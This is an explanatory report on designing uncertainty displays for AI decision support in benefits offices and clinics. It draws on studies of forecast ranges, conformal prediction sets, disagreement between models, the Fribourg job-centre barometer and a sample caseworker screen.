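A range works well when the output is an amount. If a system recommends 20 hours of home care a week with a range of 14 to 30, a caseworker who thinks 26 is right barely disagrees with it, while one who thinks 45 is right needs strong evidence.

Rollwagen and colleagues tested forecast ranges with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts as ward managers or their assistants. Software forecast how much nursing a ward would need over the next 30 days and how many staff would be absent. Each participant used it with and without a shaded band showing the 95 percent range, in random order. Participants could press a button to read that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. A third version, which always came last, added a comparison of earlier forecasts with what had happened.

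Participants were good at finding the days when the shift plan needed changing, scoring 0.96 without the band and 0.94 with it, where 1 is perfect. But they scored only 0.38 when asked on which days the forecast of care demand was least uncertain. Their average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7 when the band appeared, while their performance did not change significantly. Confidence was 4.44 in the version with past results, but that increase could be due to chance.

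Lower confidence can be appropriate, since a forecast for next month deserves some doubt. But these participants became less confident without learning to tell the certain days from the uncertain ones. The study was small, and the researchers drew the ranges by hand to suit the tasks. Still, the study is a good reason to state the range in a sentence, such as "six nurses, possibly as few as four or as many as eight", and to test whether staff understand the wording.

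Other displays have raised confidence without improving decisions. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians felt more confident in their diagnoses when using a system that let them examine the basis for its predictions, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Explaining the AI's uncertainty may also make little difference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared about 200 people who received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. The three groups reported similar confidence in their decisions and similar reliance on the AI. Participants were slightly less confident when the AI's certainty was low (about 5.6 out of 7) than when it was high (5.9).

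An institution should therefore judge a display by how often staff override wrong outputs and how often they override right ones, not by how confident staff feel.

### Short lists and their guarantee

A system can give a list of plausible answers instead of a single one. Researchers call this list a prediction set and usually build it with a method called conformal prediction. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* describes the method for a system that classifies skin lesions, using about 500 cases that were new to the system. A benefits office could do the same in four steps.

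1. Take 500 closed cases with known answers that the developers did not use to build the system.
2. Note the probability that the system gives to the right answer in each case.
3. Find the cut-off that at least 95 percent of these probabilities reach. With 500 cases, it is the 25th lowest. Suppose it is 0.12.
4. In each new case, list every answer with a probability of 0.12 or more.

Suppose a claimant's travel record shows a long absence. The system gives a probability of 0.58 that she has moved abroad, 0.27 that she is on a long trip, 0.09 that the record belongs to someone else, and 0.06 that she has a government posting overseas. The list contains the move and the long trip.

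The method guarantees that the right answer will be on the list in at least 95 percent of new cases on average, if those cases resemble the 500 old ones. The share of lists that contain the right answer is called coverage. Because the guarantee is an average, it can hide poor results for a minority. If the list contains the right answer for 98 percent of 900 ordinary claimants and 68 percent of 100 unusual ones, coverage is exactly 95 percent. The office should therefore check coverage separately for groups such as self-employed claimants.

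How much a list helps depends on what the caseworker can find out. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is on the list with someone who picks from the list at random. If the right answer is one of four, the expert finds it and the guesser has a 25 percent chance. A caseworker is closer to the expert if they can phone the claimant, and closer to the guesser if they have only the system's data.

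A list of possible answers gets shorter when the system has better information. In *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), which tested AI agents for scientific work, a version given only the question needed an average of 3.6 answers per list to reach about 97 percent coverage. A version also given information about the current state of the work needed 1.5. Shorter lists seem to help people. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) examined data on people who used such lists to classify images. These people were more accurate with smaller lists that included the right answer, unless the task was too easy for the list to matter.

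A short list can also do harm if it leaves out an answer the employee would have chosen. She should be free to choose an answer that isn't listed, since up to one list in 20 may lack the right one. Long lists can mislead as well. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared such lists with labels from several experts and found that the lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

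A list of possible answers is hard to use with the rule for overriding because it normally leaves out their probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.12, two listed answers could have probabilities of 87 and 13 percent, or 50 percent each. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls the best use of a prediction set "underdefined", partly for this reason. The office can partly solve this by showing a frequency beside each answer.

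In a yes-or-no decision, a list containing both answers means little more than "unsure". *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of lung cancer patients, sensibly advises doctors to read such a list as a sign that the measurements do not settle the question, not that the treatment will fail. The doctor should therefore monitor the patient more closely or order more tests before changing the treatment. A caseworker who sees both "stop" and "continue" should likewise look for more information, and keep the payment going while she does.

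### Words of doubt and missing facts

A chatbot's statement that "I'm not certain" is useful only if it appears more often when the chatbot is wrong. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a language model's average confidence in its correct and wrong clinical decisions differed by only 0.9 to 2.3 points. When the researchers added a clinician's valid view of the case, the model's confidence fell for wrong decisions and rose for correct ones.

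Arguing with a chatbot is a poor way for staff to test it, because getting it to agree does not provide an independent second opinion. The same researchers measured how often GPT-4o switched from a wrong answer to the right one after a clinician disagreed. It switched 90 percent of the time when the clinician was a specialist in the field and gave a supporting view, and 36 percent of the time when the specialist gave no supporting view. The clinicians in this test were right, so the figures don't show how often the model would agree with someone who was wrong.

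An office that uses words to show uncertainty should define them itself. It could show "unsure" whenever fewer than 85 percent of past outputs with a similar score were right, and print that definition on the screen. It could also leave out the recommendation in those cases. McLaughlin and Spiess cite research by Noti and Chen in which withholding some advice made people rely more on the advice they did receive. They add that forcing people to make an active decision may reduce distortion when they know better than the algorithm.

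A notice about the inputs is more specific than a general warning that the system is uncertain. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* distinguishes uncertainty caused by a lack of evidence from uncertainty caused by conflicting evidence, and suggests that clinicians may find this easier to interpret than the usual technical categories. In a benefits office, the distinction affects what the caseworker does next. If the system has no wage record since November, she should look for one. If it has a recent UK wage record and a foreign address, she needs to find out whether both can be true and, if not, which is wrong.

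### Two models and 19,545 applicants

When two equally accurate models disagree about a person, that person's score depends partly on which model the institution happened to choose. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied this at a highly selective US university that received 19,545 applications in its 2022 regular admissions round. They trained two models on past decisions to predict admission. Both used the same method and kinds of information, but one learned from one year of applicants and the other from two.

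Each model placed applicants in bands from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they gave different bands to 73.2 percent of applicants. For about a fifth of all applicants, the bands were at least three apart. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw.

The choice had little effect. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results rule out an average effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of one point would still have increased their chances by about a quarter.

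Lee and colleagues could not tell whether officers gave the score little weight or used it but discounted small differences. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to focus, not as a recommendation. The result may not hold for a caseworker who has two minutes to decide and a screen showing "stop payment".

The experiment varied the score but did not display any uncertainty. Officers saw one number and did not know which model had produced it, so the results do not show how they would have reacted to a message that the models disagreed. Going by these results, a message triggered by any difference in band would appear on almost three applications out of four, and officers would probably learn to ignore it, as doctors do with drug warnings. Requiring a difference of at least three bands would cut that to about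 one in five. In a benefits office, the message should appear only when one model would stop the payment and the other would continue it.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. Two models that use the same outdated wage data will probably make the same mistake, and people are more easily misled when two AI systems give the same wrong answer. The office should tell staff that the output can be wrong even when no message appears.

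### The job centre barometer in Fribourg

A display can also change how staff think others will judge them. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses an experiment from 2013 and 2014 with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers at public job centres in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. After first meeting a job seeker, the caseworker answered questions about the person's motivation and job search, then estimated how many days the person would take to find work. In a random half of cases, the caseworker then saw an algorithm's prediction on a "barometer" with four bands.

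The job centres wanted staff to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment, but caseworkers gave more attention to people with good prospects. When the algorithm predicted 90 days of unemployment or less, seeing the prediction raised the chance of a second meeting within 30 days by about 6 percentage points. It made little difference for people with longer predictions. The job seekers who got the extra attention found work sooner, without ending up in lower-paid jobs.

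Arni and Körtner think caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. If a supervisor can see that the algorithm expected someone to find work quickly, a long spell of unemployment looks like the caseworker's fault. They did not measure blame directly. But caseworkers who saw no prediction did not favour the people they themselves expected to find work quickly, so a preference for easy cases does not explain the result.

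The barometer deserved very little weight. Its predictions explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3 percent. Each extra 100 days in the barometer's prediction went with only about four more days of unemployment, compared with 33 more days for each extra 100 in caseworkers' estimates. Caseworkers did not know how imprecise the barometer was, and its developers had expected it to do better, based on its results on the data they used to build it.

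A line on the barometer saying how accurate its predictions had been for new job seekers would have been more useful than the four bands. To measure that, the job centres would have had to run the algorithm on new job seekers for several months before showing anyone its predictions. They could also have kept individual predictions out of performance discussions.

### Asking staff to judge first

If staff record their own view before they see the system's output, the output cannot influence that view. Similarly, Germany's breast screening software held back its prompt until the radiologist had assessed the scan. With the first view on record, the institution can also see whether the output changed an employee's mind for better or worse.

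People may hold on to their own answer too firmly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question alone, could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and then saw an explanation. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. Seeing its answer improved their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8 percent, so they would have done much better by accepting all of the AI's answers. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make them more accurate.

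Participants who were more confident at the start were less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 42 percent. Someone with an even chance of switching would have about a 16 percent chance if they were three points more confident. This reluctance to switch helps when confident people tend to be right, but these participants were often wrong.

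Asking staff for their own judgement before they see the system's is most useful when they have information the system lacks, for example when a caseworker has just spoken to the claimant. Because this takes time, a benefits office could ask for it in one in 20 cases, chosen at random. That would be enough to show whether the system is misleading staff, without slowing every decision.

### Extra work and lost trust

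Managers may object that uncertainty displays slow staff down and make them doubt good advice, and there is some evidence for both concerns. In Fribourg, caseworkers found the questionnaire behind the predictions slow and repetitive, and most refused to complete it until supervisors made it almost compulsory. The nurses and shift planners lost confidence without making better decisions. Gosciak and colleagues warn that a general caution about a chatbot's limits could make caseworkers distrust its correct suggestions, which they already underused. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) adds that clinicians may ignore information about uncertainty if it is too complex or fits poorly into their work, and treat each output as simply correct or incorrect.

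However, Rollwagen and colleagues cite a study by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which 17 people without specialist training estimated house prices. Seeing the system's uncertainty led them to think more analytically and rely less blindly on the system. The study was small and qualitative, and the task was hypothetical, so it is weaker evidence than a trial with professionals.

Whether an uncertainty display is worth adding depends on what staff do when they see it. Suppose a system stops 1,000 payments, 100 of them wrongly. It marks 200 of the stops as uncertain, of which 60 are wrong and 140 are right.

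| What staff do with the 200 unsure stops | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Accept them all | 900 |
| Override them all | 820 |
| Check them all and correct 45 errors | 945 |
| Check them all and correct 45 errors, but wrongly reverse 28 right stops | 917 |

Staff who treat "unsure" as "wrong" do more harm than good. The screen should therefore ask them to check, and make checking easy.

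The display does create work, since checking the 200 cases takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. But staff find an error every 22 minutes, compared with every 67 minutes if they checked 200 random stops with the same skill. The objection is strongest when a display marks most cases as unsure, or marks cases that staff can't resolve. In those situations, the office should improve the system or its data before adding anything to the screen.

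### A sample screen

The invented screen below applies these findings to the child benefit case from the override log. In that case, the caseworker saw only a recommendation to stop the payment and a confidence figure of 86 percent.

| Part of the screen | What the caseworker reads | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Check before stopping this payment. | Judgement |
| How sure | Of 100 past stops with a similar score, 86 were right and 14 were wrong. | Some evidence: a frequency helped in the skin cancer experiment |
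| What is uncertain | Whether the claimant still lives in the UK. | Judgement |
| Why | Missing: wage records after 30 November. Incomplete: travel records may not show a return through Ireland. | Evidence that these gaps caused errors at HMRC; judgement that showing them will help |
| What would settle it | Recent payslips for work in the UK would support continuing. A confirmed move abroad would support stopping, unless a legal exception applies. | Evidence that payroll checks found eligible parents; judgement about the wording |
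| What you may do | Search payroll or phone the claimant. Payment continues while you check. You may continue it without approval if you record the fact you relied on. | Judgement, and the office's own rules |

The figure of 86 has to come from the office's own results on recent cases. If the office has too few recent cases, the screen should show that the system's accuracy is unknown for this kind of claim.

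The line about what would settle the case is the most promising part of the screen, but a trial in Colorado suggests its benefits may be modest. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that suggested topics and drafted follow-up questions for unemployment claims. Eight adjudicators, who decide such claims, worked on 200 past cases with and without the tool. It saved an average of four seconds, which could be chance, and raised the average number of questions from 3.8 to 4.3. Reviewers who did not know which drafts involved the tool saw no clear difference in quality.

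All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, so asking them would not have shown that it made little difference on average. It may have helped some of them. Two said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Without it, their drafts had been weaker than their colleagues'. The benefits office could therefore show the full screen to new staff and let experienced staff open the details when they want them.

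Before adopting the screen, the office should compare it with the old one in a randomised trial using planted errors. If staff catch 40 percent of the errors with the old screen and the office hopes for 55 percent with the new one, it needs about 170 planted errors for each version to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. It would need more if a few employees handled most of the cases.
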